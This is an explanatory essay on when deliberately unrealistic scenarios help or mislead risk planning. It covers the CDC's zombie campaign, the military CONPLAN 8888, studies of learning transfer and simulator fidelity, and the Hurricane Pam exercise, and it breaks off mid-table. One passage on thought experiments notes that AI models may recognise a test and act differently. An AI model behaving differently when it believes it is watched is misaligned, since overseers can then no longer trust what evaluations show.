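# When deliberately unrealistic scenarios help or mislead risk planning

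## What an unrealistic scenario is for, and how learning carries over

A scenario is a described course of events that people use for thinking, practice or testing, whether or not anyone expects it to happen. Governments write scenarios to prepare for epidemics and floods, companies to try out strategies, and AI researchers to see what a model does under pressure. Most people who write scenarios want them to be lifelike, but some choose a deliberately unrealistic scenario, whose details they know are false or very unlikely. They often do this because a zombie outbreak or an invented virus holds people's attention better than a real disease.

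Suppose a household packs an emergency kit for zombies, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) half-jokingly encouraged Americans to do in 2011. The family boxes up water, tinned food, a torch and a week's medicines, and agrees where to meet if the phones fail. Two years later the river floods, the power goes off, and the family relies on the kit for three days. The kit works because a flood would cause some of the same problems as a zombie outbreak, such as closed shops, no tap water and a wait for help.

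The zombies are the invented detail. The claim, which is what a scenario's makers assert about the real world, is that an emergency may cut a household off for several days and that a box of supplies packed beforehand will last them until it ends. Anyone who disputes the scenario has to dispute that claim, and the fact that zombies don't exist is not evidence against it.

The same family could have learned something harmful. Hiding from zombies might well mean barricading the door and going down to the cellar, which is a dangerous place to be in a flood.

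### Scenarios, forecasts and planning assumptions

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and later events count as evidence for or against it. "This street has a one in fifty chance of flooding next year" is a forecast. A planning assumption is a figure or condition that an organisation adopts to decide how much to prepare. If the family assumes three days without tap water, they can work out how many bottles to buy. They need not think three days is the most likely outcome, but they have reason to choose the number carefully because it affects how much they spend.

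People can draw planning assumptions from a scenario, though it is neither a prediction nor a budget. The British government does this deliberately with its reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of a risk. Confusion starts when a number's status changes between documents, for example when a figure invented to give an exercise urgency is later presented as the expected death toll.

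### What scenarios are for

How realistic a scenario has to be depends on its purpose. Scenarios meant to attract attention need the least realism. The absurdity of a zombie scenario gets people to read a list of supplies they would otherwise skip, and only the list has to be accurate.

When people practise a procedure, the steps matter far more than the cause of the emergency. A hospital can rehearse evacuating a ward because of an imaginary fire, gas leak or even dragon, as long as the staff push real beds through real doors.

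If a bed turns out not to fit the lift, the rehearsal has also found a gap in the plan. Planners often look for gaps through a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which people say what they would do as an invented emergency unfolds. To find them, the exercise needs to use the real phone lists, stock levels and legal powers, and the invented threat needs to strain these roughly as a real one would. If a discussion of a made-up virus reveals that nobody present has the authority to close the schools, that finding is still useful after the exercise, but a shortage of a drug that treats only the made-up virus is not a useful finding. In a red-team exercise, people or programs search more aggressively for failures in a plan or system by acting as an adversary or setting up hard cases.

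Scenario planning tests a strategy against several different futures instead of one forecast, to widen the range of futures that managers consider. No single future has to be likely, but each must be internally consistent and managers must take it seriously. Absurd scenarios are therefore probably less suitable here than anywhere else.

A thought experiment, an imagined case used to test or illustrate a general statement, can show that a mechanism is possible. One coherent counterexample, however odd its details, is enough to refute the statement "a machine with a harmless goal can do no harm", as long as the link between cause and effect holds. It doesn't show how often such harm would happen. Researchers do something similar by experiment when they contrive a situation to see whether an AI model can misbehave at all. Test awareness complicates these experiments. It is a model's recognition,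 stated or internal, that it may be in a test and not in real use, and it may change how the model acts.

### The general and the tumour

Practising for a zombie outbreak can prepare people for a flood only if they can apply what they learn in one situation to a different one, which psychologists call transfer. They have studied it between situations at least as different as these. Their best-known experiments use the radiation problem, a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour but can use rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. The neatest solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up to a destructive dose only where they meet.

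Few people think of this without help. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether a story on an unrelated subject could supply the idea. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups and sends one down each road, so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

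In one experiment the students read the story, heard that it might give them some hints, and then tackled the tumour problem. Of these 47 students, 76% produced all or part of the solution, compared with 8% of the 50 who had read no story. A third group read a version in which the general only wants to stage a parade that the whole country can see, and 49% of them produced all or part of the solution. That version kept the fortress, the roads and almost the same manoeuvre, but it lacked the difficulty that the original shared with the doctor's problem, where the target needs a large force that its surroundings cannot bear.

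Those students knew that the story might help. In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise three stories as a recall task, with the general's in the middle, and then gave them the tumour problem. Twelve students read a sentence suggesting that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of them (92%) solved the problem. Of the 15 who did not get that sentence, three (20%) solved it. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and reported that they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps one student in fifteen made the connection alone. Both groups had recalled the general's story about equally well, so the students who failed without the hint had not forgotten the story but did not recognise that it held the answer.

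The groups were small, and the two irrelevant stories may have made it harder to notice the connection. Without those two stories, 41% of 17 students solved the problem after the relevant story and before any hint. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical rates for this line of work of about 10% with no story, 30% with a story, and 75% with a story and a hint. Even the 30% may overstate how often students notice the connection unaided, because some could have guessed that an experimenter who hands out a story and then a puzzle means the story to help.

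Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, looked for ways to help people see the connection for themselves. With a single story, they tried having students summarise it and stating its underlying principle. The clearer gain came from adding a second story with the same solution, in which a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw their buckets of water all at once. Students who wrote down how the two stories were alike solved the tumour problem more often, both before and after a hint, than students who had read one relevant story and one unrelated one. Students whose written comparisons included more of the shared solution were also more likely to solve the problem. The likely explanation is that comparing the stories helps students set aside details such as the soldiers and buckets and learn the general rule of applying many small forces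 from all sides at once.

In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) separated the effect of reading a second story from the effect of comparing the two stories. They then made the test harder by putting an unrelated task or a week between the stories and the problem. The rates below come from three of their experiments, with 15 to 35 students in each row.

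| Stories | Tumour problem given | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, hint included |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant, one unrelated, not compared | at once | 25% | 30% |
| Two relevant, not compared | at once | 16% | 74% |
| Two relevant, compared | at once | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant, compared | after a 30-minute unrelated task | 11% | 71% |
| Two relevant, compared | a week later | 7% | 47% |
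| Three relevant, compared with guided questions | a week later | 74% | 91% |

Reading two stories without comparing them helped people no more than reading one, until they were given the hint. Comparing the stories tripled the rate at which people solved the problem without the hint, but the gain disappeared after they spent half an hour on someone else's questionnaire. Smaller changes of setting can also remove the benefit. Needham and Begg (1991) describe an experiment by Spencer and Weisberg in which the effect did not appear when a new experimenter handed over the problem in a different ink and typeface.

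The last row is encouraging but hard to interpret. For those 23 students, Catrambone and Holyoak added a third story, asked pointed questions about what the stories had in common, and worded the problem to mention the rays arriving "all at once". They could not tell which of these changes produced the result. Comparison does seem to help outside this puzzle. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) found that novice negotiators who compared two cases did markedly better than novices who studied two cases separately.

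Surface similarity also helps people notice that an earlier case is relevant. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 students whose psychology textbook had covered the radiation problem three to seven days earlier. The new problem concerned a broken filament inside a sealed lightbulb. A laser strong enough to mend the filament would also shatter the glass. Without a hint, 81% of these students found the converging-beams solution, compared with 10% of ten students who had used other textbooks. A laser resembles an X-ray much more than an army does. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Koh found that whether people thought of the earlier case depended on both surface features and structural features, which affect whether a solution works. Once people were told about the earlier case, structural features mattered more.

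This suggests that the main drawback of an outlandish scenario is that people may not notice when its lessons apply. They can learn something sound from a zombie exercise and never think of it during a flood, because the two look nothing alike. A hint solves much of this problem, and it may also help to discuss afterwards what the same plan would have meant in a flood or a power cut. Some results of an exercise, such as a full box of emergency supplies or a corrected phone list, are useful whether or not anyone remembers the exercise.

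The evidence is limited because the participants were mostly students, working alone on a puzzle with one elegant answer. Emergency staff have colleagues, checklists and habits to prompt them.

### How lifelike a rehearsal has to be

Trainers who build simulations argue about fidelity, the likeness of a simulation to the real situation. Physical fidelity is likeness in appearance, while functional fidelity is likeness in the decisions and skills the simulation requires. A simulation can be high in one and low in the other. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives the example of instructors who use chicken breasts to teach doctors to find a blood vessel with ultrasound. A chicken breast doesn't look or feel like a patient, but it has the physical properties the task requires.

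Medicine is a good field for studying whether physical fidelity improves learning, since its simulators range from kitchen leftovers to manikins costing close to six figures. Studies had regularly shown that people learn from the expensive ones, but most had compared them with no training at all, which cannot show whether the realism made the difference. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, therefore collected 24 studies that compared high-fidelity simulators with low-fidelity ones and measured clinical performance. The studies covered listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex tasks such as resuscitation. Both kinds of simulator consistently led to better performance than no training. Nearly all the studies showed no significant advantage for high-fidelity simulators, and the average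 differences ranged from 1% to 2%.

Later work has softened that result for one field. *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 25 randomised trials with 1,987 trainees. At the end of the course, trainees who had used high-fidelity manikins scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on knowledge and 0.36 higher on skill than trainees who had used simpler ones. Those differences would move an average trainee up to about the 59th percentile on knowledge and the 64th on skill. The knowledge advantage had gone in the four trials that tested it again after three months, although two trials found that some benefit to skill remained. The skill figure needs some caution because the pooled estimate for all comparisons, 0.63, is higher than the estimate for either of the subgroups it should combine, which suggests that the subgroup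 analyses left out some trials.

Surgical training looks more like the 2012 picture. In *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* (2026), virtual-reality simulators beat conventional teaching by 0.89 standard deviations and plain box trainers beat it by 0.71, so the cheaper box trainers provided most of the gain. The difference between the two was not significant, though the comparison is indirect because the figures come from different trials.

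Hamstra and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training*, proposed replacing the word "fidelity" with physical resemblance and "functional task alignment", and emphasizing the alignment. Which parts of the task a simulation has to match depends on the lesson. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* suggests a banana skin for a beginner learning to stitch and an actor for a doctor learning to hold a difficult conversation. Appearance can matter too when it is part of the task. *Customizing virtual interpersonal skills training applications may not improve trainee performance* gives the example of a flight simulator with buttons in the wrong place, which may lead a trainee to press the wrong one in the aircraft.

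This evidence does not quite justify a zombie drill, because the medical trials did not test training on a false emergency. Trainees who practise on a cheap manikin are still treating a cardiac arrest, the same emergency they will later face. That difference also explains how appearance can matter so little in the hospital and so much in the radiation experiments. A nurse whose patient's heart has stopped does not have to work out that this resembles the training course, whereas students given the tumour problem had to make the connection themselves and usually failed. An unrealistic scenario therefore looks safest where something will prompt people to use what they learned, such as an alarm, a written plan or a colleague who remembers the drill.

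### Two ways to fail

A scenario fails if nothing carries over from it, or if the wrong thing does. In the first case, people enjoy the exercise, but nobody changes the plan or fills the box, and the real event does not remind them of the exercise when it comes. Gick and Holyoak's study shows the second case. When students were asked to solve the general's problem for themselves, 24 of 45 suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the rays over time, which harms the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Only three of the other 21 did. The students may not have believed in the idea, since the instructions invited every idea, good or bad, but they do seem to have carried it over from the fortress problem. A good story can also keep people from thinking of other solutions. Among students who had read no story, 28% thought of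 protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the attack on the fortress.

A scenario also fails if its audience mistakes the invented detail for the claim. Some people believe the detail and conclude that the agency expects an outbreak of this exact virus in this exact year, or knows something it has not told them. Others see that the detail is silly and reject the claim too. The second mistake is harder to spot because these people are right that a zombie outbreak won't happen.

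Making a scenario more realistic so that its lessons carry over can also make it easier to mistake for a prediction. If a planner replaces the zombies with a plausible virus, a death toll and mock news bulletins, participants will have more to recognise when a real epidemic arrives, but people who weren't in the exercise will also have more details to misread as a forecast.

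## Zombies in public health and military planning

In the spring of 2011, two parts of the US government wrote zombie scenarios for nearly opposite reasons. The CDC published its scenario on a public blog, hoping to reach as many people as possible. Planners at US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, wanted a training scenario that would do no harm if outsiders came across it.

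### The CDC's blog post

The idea came from the CDC's Twitter followers. When staff asked them what emergencies they were prepared for, most said floods or hurricanes, but some said zombies. According to *Going Viral*, a CDC conference abstract about the campaign, the staff used the joke to draw attention to the coming hurricane season. They wanted to raise awareness of personal preparedness and reach new audiences, and they planned to keep costs down by reusing existing advice.

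"Preparedness 101: Zombie Apocalypse" appeared on 16 May 2011 under the name of Ali Khan, who headed the CDC's preparedness office. (Some later accounts wrongly call him the director of the whole agency.) After a mock history of zombies, Khan (2011) lists the usual contents of an emergency kit: a gallon of water per person per day, food that keeps, medicines, a few tools and a battery radio, soap and bleach, blankets, copies of important documents and first-aid supplies. He then sets out a four-step plan in which the family finds out which emergencies are likely in its area, picks one meeting place just outside the house and another outside the neighbourhood, lists its emergency contacts, including one in another state, and works out several routes out of town. Khan ends by explaining that the CDC would handle zombies like any other disease outbreak, with laboratory tests, contact tracing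 and quarantine.

Nearly every mention of zombies is paired with something real. The meeting place is for when zombies invade the home or a hurricane forces the town to evacuate, and the first-aid supplies won't help with a zombie bite but will treat cuts from a tornado. Maggie Silver, a CDC communicator, explained in SmartBrief's *Social media to die for* that the staff did this so that people would realize the zombies were a joke. The pairing probably also helped readers transfer the advice to real emergencies, because it gave them the kind of hint that most of Gick and Holyoak's students needed.

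The advice suits a hurricane, when a family needs two or three days of supplies and a planned route out of town. Khan also mentions pandemics, but the zombie scenario has poor functional fidelity for them. The taps keep running in a pandemic, and leaving town fast is bad advice when travellers may carry the infection. During Covid-19, governments asked people to stay at home for weeks and wear masks, which are not on Khan's list.

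The post drew far more attention than the staff had expected. *Going Viral*, Silver's (2012) slides for a talk about the campaign, shows traffic rising from under 80 page views an hour to over 30,000, when the blog's servers crashed. A typical CDC post got between 1,000 and 3,000 hits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zombie apocalypse CDC campaign crashes website*. This one got 2,324,517 page views in a week, according to the National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015). *Zombies Gone Viral* (Kruvand and Silver, 2013) puts the eventual audience at nearly 5 million.

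Silver gives the cost as $87 and estimates that news coverage reached 3.6 billion viewers. That is about half of everyone alive in 2011, so the estimate is presumably the sum of every outlet's audience, with the same people counted many times. The page views are better evidence, though one reader can also account for several of them.

The CDC followed up with posters, T-shirts, e-cards, a graphic novella, a video contest and lesson plans for schools. Other public bodies copied the idea. Carolina Angles' *Zombie Preparedness* (2017), an article on a city-planning blog, reports that the governor of Kansas had proclaimed October "Zombie Preparedness Month" every year since 2014, and that the Illinois House passed a resolution in 2017 urging residents to store 72 hours of supplies. The CDC's *Zombie Preparedness* page was still online in January 2021 and described the campaign as "a very effective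 platform", but the agency had retired it by 2022.

### Whether readers prepared

This attention is not evidence that anyone packed an emergency kit. Two studies from 2015 examined whether people did, and neither found that the zombie theme helped.

In *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* (2015), Julia Daisy Fraustino and Liang Ma interviewed a campaign manager, reviewed the CDC's own figures and ran an experiment. They randomly assigned students to read either the zombie post or the same post with natural disasters in place of the zombies. They also varied the medium, showing some students the text in a social media format and others in a traditional one. Cision's *Walking dead gone viral*, a press release about the study, reports that 232 college students took part and afterwards filled in a questionnaire about what they meant to do.

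Students who had read about zombies reported weaker intentions to get a kit, make a plan, be prepared or look for more information. All four differences were statistically significant, and the medium made no difference.

The gap that Fraustino and Ma observed was statistically significant. If about 116 students read each version, a simple comparison would give that result only if the group averages differed by at least roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A gap that size would put the average student who read the zombie version at about the 40th percentile of those who read the serious version. The true gap could be smaller, because studies of this size are more likely to find a significant difference when chance has exaggerated it. *Communicating with children and adolescents about the risk of natural disasters*, a review of disaster communication, describes intentions as relatively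 low in all versions.

Fraustino and Ma explain their result by saying that joking about a disaster makes it seem less serious. That is plausible, but their design cannot isolate the effect of humour. When they replaced the zombies with natural disasters, they both removed the jokes and gave readers more real dangers to think about, and either change could have strengthened intentions. Testing a funny post about hurricanes would help to separate the two. The wider field has the same weakness. Miczo and Zhao, in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most of the experiments compared a funny item with an unfunny one without varying particular features of the humour.

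Kruvand and Bryant (2015), in *Zombie Apocalypse*, asked whether the CDC's zombie campaign could teach young people about preparedness and prompt them to put together a kit and a plan. Kruvand had written a favourable case study of the campaign with Silver two years earlier. According to Carolina Angles's summary, one group of undergraduates saw the zombie material, another saw the CDC's traditional material, and both answered an online survey about preparedness. The zombie group did not do significantly better or worse than the other group.

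One study found that the zombies made readers less inclined to prepare. Kruvand and Bryant found no clear difference, but this does not prove that zombie material and ordinary advice work equally well, since a survey of students can easily miss a modest gap. Most importantly for the CDC, neither study found that the zombies had a measurable advantage over ordinary advice once people were reading.

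Both studies relied on students, who were close to the young audience the CDC wanted. But many students live in shared housing and may leave emergency supplies to a parent or landlord. A bigger problem is that both studies measured stated intentions, and neither tracked what its readers did in an actual hurricane. People who say they will pack a kit often don't, and someone who has just read a joke may tick a lower number on the questionnaire without being any less likely to buy bottled water.

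Humour has a better record in research on other health messages. *Health message outcomes of humor appeals*, a systematic review of 62 experiments, finds that humour influences attitudes and behaviour, but advises against using it for severe or high-risk conditions or with some audiences, including young people and parents. The CDC was writing for young people about deadly emergencies, so Fraustino and Ma's result fits the wider evidence fairly well. It is no reason to drop jokes from messages about, for example, sunscreen.

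### Reach against persuasion

The CDC's stated objectives were to raise awareness and reach new audiences, and Fraustino and Ma accept that the campaign achieved them. A defender could therefore say that these studies measured something the CDC never promised, but the CDC also used the campaign to urge people to act, with the slogan "Get a Kit, Make a Plan, Be Prepared".

According to Kruvand and Bryant, the agency also wanted young people to assemble a kit and make a plan. Raising awareness protects people in a hurricane only if some of them then prepare.

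A better defence of the zombie post is that it reached more readers. Everyone in an experiment is given something to read, but most people who read the zombie post would never have opened a serious one. Silver quotes a commenter who said it was probably the only way to get them onto the CDC's website. The number of kits a post produces is its number of readers multiplied by the change in the share of them who pack one. The readership figures below are roughly real, using page views as a proxy for readers, but the changes in share are invented to illustrate the calculation.

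| Post | Readers | Change in share who pack a kit | Extra kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 3,000 | up 5 percentage points | 150 |
| Zombie, much less persuasive | 2,300,000 | up 1 point | 23,000 |
| Zombie, barely persuasive | 2,300,000 | up 0.01 points | 230 |
| Zombie, discouraging | 2,300,000 | down 0.1 points | 2,300 fewer |

The zombie post had about 775 times as many readers, so its total effect was larger unless it was less than 1/775 as persuasive per reader. A gap of a quarter of a standard deviation is far too small to offset the difference in readership. The zombie post would still have a large advantage if page views overstated the number of attentive readers tenfold.

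The last row should worry the CDC most, because a post that reaches many people can do more harm as well as more good. Fraustino and Ma suggest in their summary for the National Communication Association that the post may have lowered some young readers' intentions to prepare. Their experiment can't show this, because all four groups read some version of the message. The results are also consistent with the zombie post helping a little and the serious post helping more. Adding a fifth group that read nothing would have shown whether the zombie post lowered intentions or just raised them less.

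The CDC's traffic figures suggest that only a small fraction of the post's readers went looking for more. Silver counts 140,000 page views on the agency's emergency website in the three weeks after the post, an increase of 1,143% over 2010. That is roughly 129,000 extra views, or at most one for every 18 of the 2.3 million views the post received in its first week. Some of the extra views must have been of the zombie post itself, since the CDC put a copy on that site. Still, even a small fraction of 2.3 million is far more people than usually read a CDC post.

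A zombie theme can attract more readers to a blog post, but a teacher with a class of thirty has the same thirty pupils whether the lesson is about zombies or floods. If the joke weakens the lesson's message, there is no larger audience to make up for it. The case for the CDC's zombie lesson plans is therefore weaker than the case for its blog post, unless pupils pay so much more attention to zombies that they learn more.

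### A war plan against zombies

U.S. Strategic Command's *CONPLAN 8888*, "Counter-Zombie Dominance", is dated 30 April 2011, about two weeks before the CDC's post. It has the form of a CONPLAN, a military concept plan that staff would develop further in a crisis. In the opening disclaimer, the planners write that they were teaching the armed forces' standard planning process to people from a local training squadron in the summers of 2009 and 2010, and found by accident that writing a "zombie survival plan" worked well as an exercise.

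The planners also had a political reason. Some of them had attended the Joint Combined Warfighting School, where the practice scenarios involved Tunisia and Nigeria, and had realised that such a scenario would cause trouble if the public mistook it for a real plan. They therefore chose a "completely-impossible scenario that could never be mistaken as a real plan". The worry was reasonable, because NATO aircraft were bombing Libya in April 2011, and a leaked American plan for operations in neighbouring Tunisia would have been hard to explain. The Hoover Institution's archive record *CONPLAN 8888 (Counter-Zombie Dominance)* (2011) adds that the fictitious scenario kept classified information out of the classroom.

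The trainees practised ordinary military planning, which meant separating facts from assumptions and an order's stated tasks from its implied ones. An order to keep people alive, for example, implies finding them water, and according to the plan, rain would matter because streams might carry the infection. The plan has six phases, from routine monitoring to restoring civil authority, and assigns forces and responsibilities. It covers eight kinds of zombie, including vegetarian ones that threaten only crops.

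The plan raises some surprisingly good planning problems. Zombies cannot be deterred, so it aims to deter the governments, terrorists and companies that might create them. Putting American strategic forces on alert could alarm Russia and China, as it could in many real crises, so the plan has the command reassure both countries that it is not preparing for war.

The zombie scenario leaves out other parts of the job. The plan states that there are almost no legal restrictions on attacking zombies, and in the fourth phase it orders defensive forces to kill all non-human life on sight. Trainees planning for Tunisia or Nigeria would have had to consider civilians, prisoners, allies and a government with its own views. The scenario therefore has good functional fidelity for learning how to put a plan together but poor fidelity for learning when force is lawful or wise. This weakness matters little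 if the course teaches only the format, which seems to have been the intention.

### What the press made of it

The plan became public in May 2014, when Foreign Policy magazine reported on it. According to the encyclopedia entry *CONOP 8888*, the headline said that the Pentagon had a plan to stop the zombie apocalypse, "Seriously". NBC Connecticut later reported that the Pentagon "maintains a contingency plan for a zombie apocalypse", but also quoted the Defense Department's statement that the document was "not a U.S. Strategic Command plan". The Escapist told readers that the plan "is not a joke", because its disclaimer said it was not designed as one. The planners had meant that it was a serious teaching aid.

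The planners' claim that nobody could ever mistake the exercise for a real plan was too strong. People did mistake it for one, or at least found it fun to write as though it were. As late as April 2026, Yost called it the military's "real zombie defense plan" in the headline of *CONPLAN 8888* (2026), although the article itself describes it as a training plan.

The planners' choice of zombies still achieved much of what they wanted. Readers who mistook the document for a real Pentagon plan had no reason to fear an invasion, and no foreign government had cause to protest. The same mistake about a plan naming Nigeria could have caused a diplomatic incident. An impossible enemy reduces the harm from misreading more than it prevents misreading. The planners also put their explanation on the first page, where any reporter who obtained the document would find it.

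Calisher (2021) recalls in *We can reject a zombie apocalypse* that a very few people similarly misunderstood the CDC's post. They criticised the agency for spending public money on something so ridiculous, because they thought the post was about zombies when the zombies were there to attract readers.

People are more likely to mistake an absurd scenario for a real one when nothing else signals that it is fictional. Steven Schlozman, the Harvard psychiatrist whose fictional paper on a zombie disease Khan mentions in his post, once discussed an invented disease on the radio. According to the New Statesman (2017), many listeners were displeased to discover that he was there to promote a novel. The disease had a medical name and a real doctor was describing it, so it evidently did not sound absurd enough for them to recognize it as fiction.

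### "This is not realistic"

Trainers also choose zombies to keep participants from arguing about whether the scenario could happen, an argument that often takes over the discussion in ordinary exercises. In UNLEASH's *Are you preparing for a zombie apocalypse, seriously?*, Markus Hällgren and David Buchanan, management researchers who use zombie fiction in training for Swedish emergency services, argue that nobody can raise this objection to zombies because everyone accepts from the start that they are unreal. They add that participants come without fixed ideas, since nobody has experienced the situation, and that more extreme fiction works better.

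The argument makes sense, but the evidence is thin. Hällgren and Buchanan support the point about complaints with a remark by one senior manager. Strategic Command's planners report that their students enjoyed the lessons and explored the basic concepts "very effectively", but this is only their impression as teachers. Drexel University staged an outbreak in its simulation laboratory. Okupniak writes in *Zombie Nation* that staff took a class to a morgue, where the bodies sat up. The exercise must have been memorable, but this description does not show what the students could do afterwards.

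*In your head, zombie* (Bonin, Thiebaut and colleagues, 2019) reports that people who rated words while imagining that they had to survive a zombie attack or avoid contamination later remembered more of the words than people who rated them for pleasantness. This lends a little support to the planners' hope that zombies would help trainees retain what they learned. But rating words for pleasantness is a weak comparison. A trainer choosing between a zombie scenario and a flood scenario would need to know whether trainees remember more from the zombie one, and would care more about memory for procedures than for words.

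A simple, direct test would be to randomly assign trainees to practise on either a zombie scenario or an invented crisis in a real country, then ask all of them to plan for a third, realistic emergency. Examiners would grade the plans without knowing which scenario each trainee had practised on. None of these trainers reports having run such a test.

Using zombies to silence complaints about realism can also silence useful objections. Participants sometimes say "this is not realistic" to avoid a hard question, but sometimes they know that the hospital has two generators, not five, or that the police have no power to close that road. An exercise meant to find gaps in a plan depends on such people speaking up. If they have agreed to accept walking corpses, they may feel pedantic questioning the generators. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling participants that only the zombies are imaginary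 and that they should challenge everything else.

Zombie stories also carry assumptions about how people behave, which are easy to miss when the zombies hold the attention. In most of these stories, society collapses and the survivors turn on one another. Hällgren and Buchanan treat this as a useful lesson about the "dark side" of behaviour, and point to stockpiling and fights over toilet rolls during Covid-19. By contrast, teachers of disaster studies at the University of Delaware use the films to examine myths about how people respond. They teach that people don't descend into mass hysteria in a disaster, and that officials who expect them to may withhold crucial information from the public. Trainees who know that zombies aren't real could well still come away from a zombie exercise believing that the panic is realistic.

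## Emergency exercises that were followed by the real event

A real outbreak will never test a zombie exercise, but hurricanes and bombings occasionally strike places where officials have recently rehearsed for something very similar. Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans thirteen months after an exercise about an invented storm, and a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena two months after the city's hospitals had practised for a bombing. The organisers of both exercises had tried to make their scenarios realistic, so these cases are better evidence about rehearsal in general than about absurd scenarios.

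### How a tabletop exercise runs

The organisers of a tabletop exercise first decide what it is for. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, ran 31 of these exercises with state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006. In *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007) write that they had expected a single session to train staff, build relationships and evaluate the department, but found that these aims can conflict. If participants choose a poor course of action, a trainer should stop and help them reconsider, but an evaluator who did so would spoil the result.

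The organisers and local officials then agree on a few problems to work on, such as finding extra hospital beds, and write a scenario that includes them. Even a small error in the scenario, such as an out-of-date hospital name, may be enough to take participants out of their roles.

RAND's sessions lasted two to eight hours and had five to 44 participants. Most scenarios opened with one or a few cases of an illness. As the fictional outbreak spread, the facilitator introduced new information at intervals and gave the group a time limit for decisions such as whether to close schools. Some facilitators did little more than this, while others led the whole discussion. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) describes facilitators who also change the number of casualties or the available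 resources during the session.

Each RAND exercise ended with a "hot wash", an immediate discussion of what had gone well and badly. The facilitators then wrote an after-action report on the strengths and weaknesses they had seen. In later exercises they also had each department choose up to three problems and start a plan to fix them.

In a full-scale exercise, staff from several agencies carry out their tasks with real equipment instead of describing what they would do, as they would in a tabletop exercise. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) explains that a tabletop can compress days into hours and is cheap and fairly relaxed. A full-scale exercise normally runs in real time and costs much more, but the pressure can expose mistakes that don't show up in a discussion. Smaller operational exercises include drills of one task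 and rehearsals that involve only the command centres. NHS England requires hospitals to hold a tabletop every year but a major live exercise only every three years.

### Hurricane Pam

In 1998 Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. Louisiana's emergency planners realised how badly prepared they were, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan for a catastrophic hurricane. The money for the exercise did not arrive until 2004.

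With so little time before the next hurricane season, the state and FEMA held an exercise to produce a plan, instead of writing the plan first and then testing it, as planners normally do. From 16 to 23 July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local government and voluntary agencies worked through the effects of an invented storm, Hurricane Pam, and drafted the plan as they went. Sean Fontenot, the state's planning chief, hoped for a plan about 70% complete.

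The Pam scenario was a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane that pushed water over the levees and left New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water. Its designers wanted the worst case that was still plausible. Fontenot feared that participants would otherwise spend the week disputing the numbers, so the designers checked key estimates with emergency managers from the 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) involved. Some trainers use zombie scenarios to avoid the same problem.

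Madhu Beriwal, whose company Innovative Emergency Management (IEM) developed the Hurricane Pam scenario for FEMA, compared it with Katrina at a hearing in January 2006. The figures below come mainly from her testimony in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006).

| | Hurricane Pam | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
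| Levees | Water flowed over them | Water flowed over them and broke through in places |
| People made homeless | 1.1 million | About 1 million |
| People without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 (homes only) |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Share of people who left beforehand | 36% | 80–90% (early estimate) |
| Deaths | 61,290 | About 1,100 known in Louisiana, with 3,000–4,000 people missing |

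The scenario was close on physical damage but far too high on deaths, partly because more people evacuated than Pam's designers assumed. They expected 36% of 1.9 million residents and tourists to leave. In the scenario, about 1.2 million people stayed, and roughly 5% of them died. If 80% to 90% left before Katrina, between 190,000 and 380,000 stayed, and Pam's death rate would have meant 10,000 to 19,000 deaths. Even if every missing person was dead, the real toll was about half the lower figure.

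The storm's path also mattered, because Pam's track put the most destructive part of the storm over the city, while Katrina passed about 15 miles to the east. An earlier planning document for the same project had allowed for 5,000 deaths in the city, which was closer to Katrina's actual toll.

Beriwal gives most of the credit for the evacuation to weather forecasters and the media, but she thinks the death toll predicted in Pam also helped push officials to act. New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation for the first time in the roughly two decades she had worked with the city. If she is right, the prediction helped keep the real death toll below the predicted one. But this is only her opinion, and she was the contractor who produced the figure.

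FEMA's staff also used the figure as a forecast. In briefing slides on 27 August 2005, two days before landfall, they listed 60,000 potential deaths and warned that Katrina would exceed the exercise's projections. The forecast erred on the side of caution, which was useful if it made anyone act faster.

### What officials used when Katrina came

IEM turned the participants' notes into a 120-page draft within two weeks of the exercise. When Katrina arrived, some of the subjects it covered were much closer to ready than others, according to the hearing testimony and *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on the disaster.

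| Subject | State of the plan | During Katrina |
|---|---|---|
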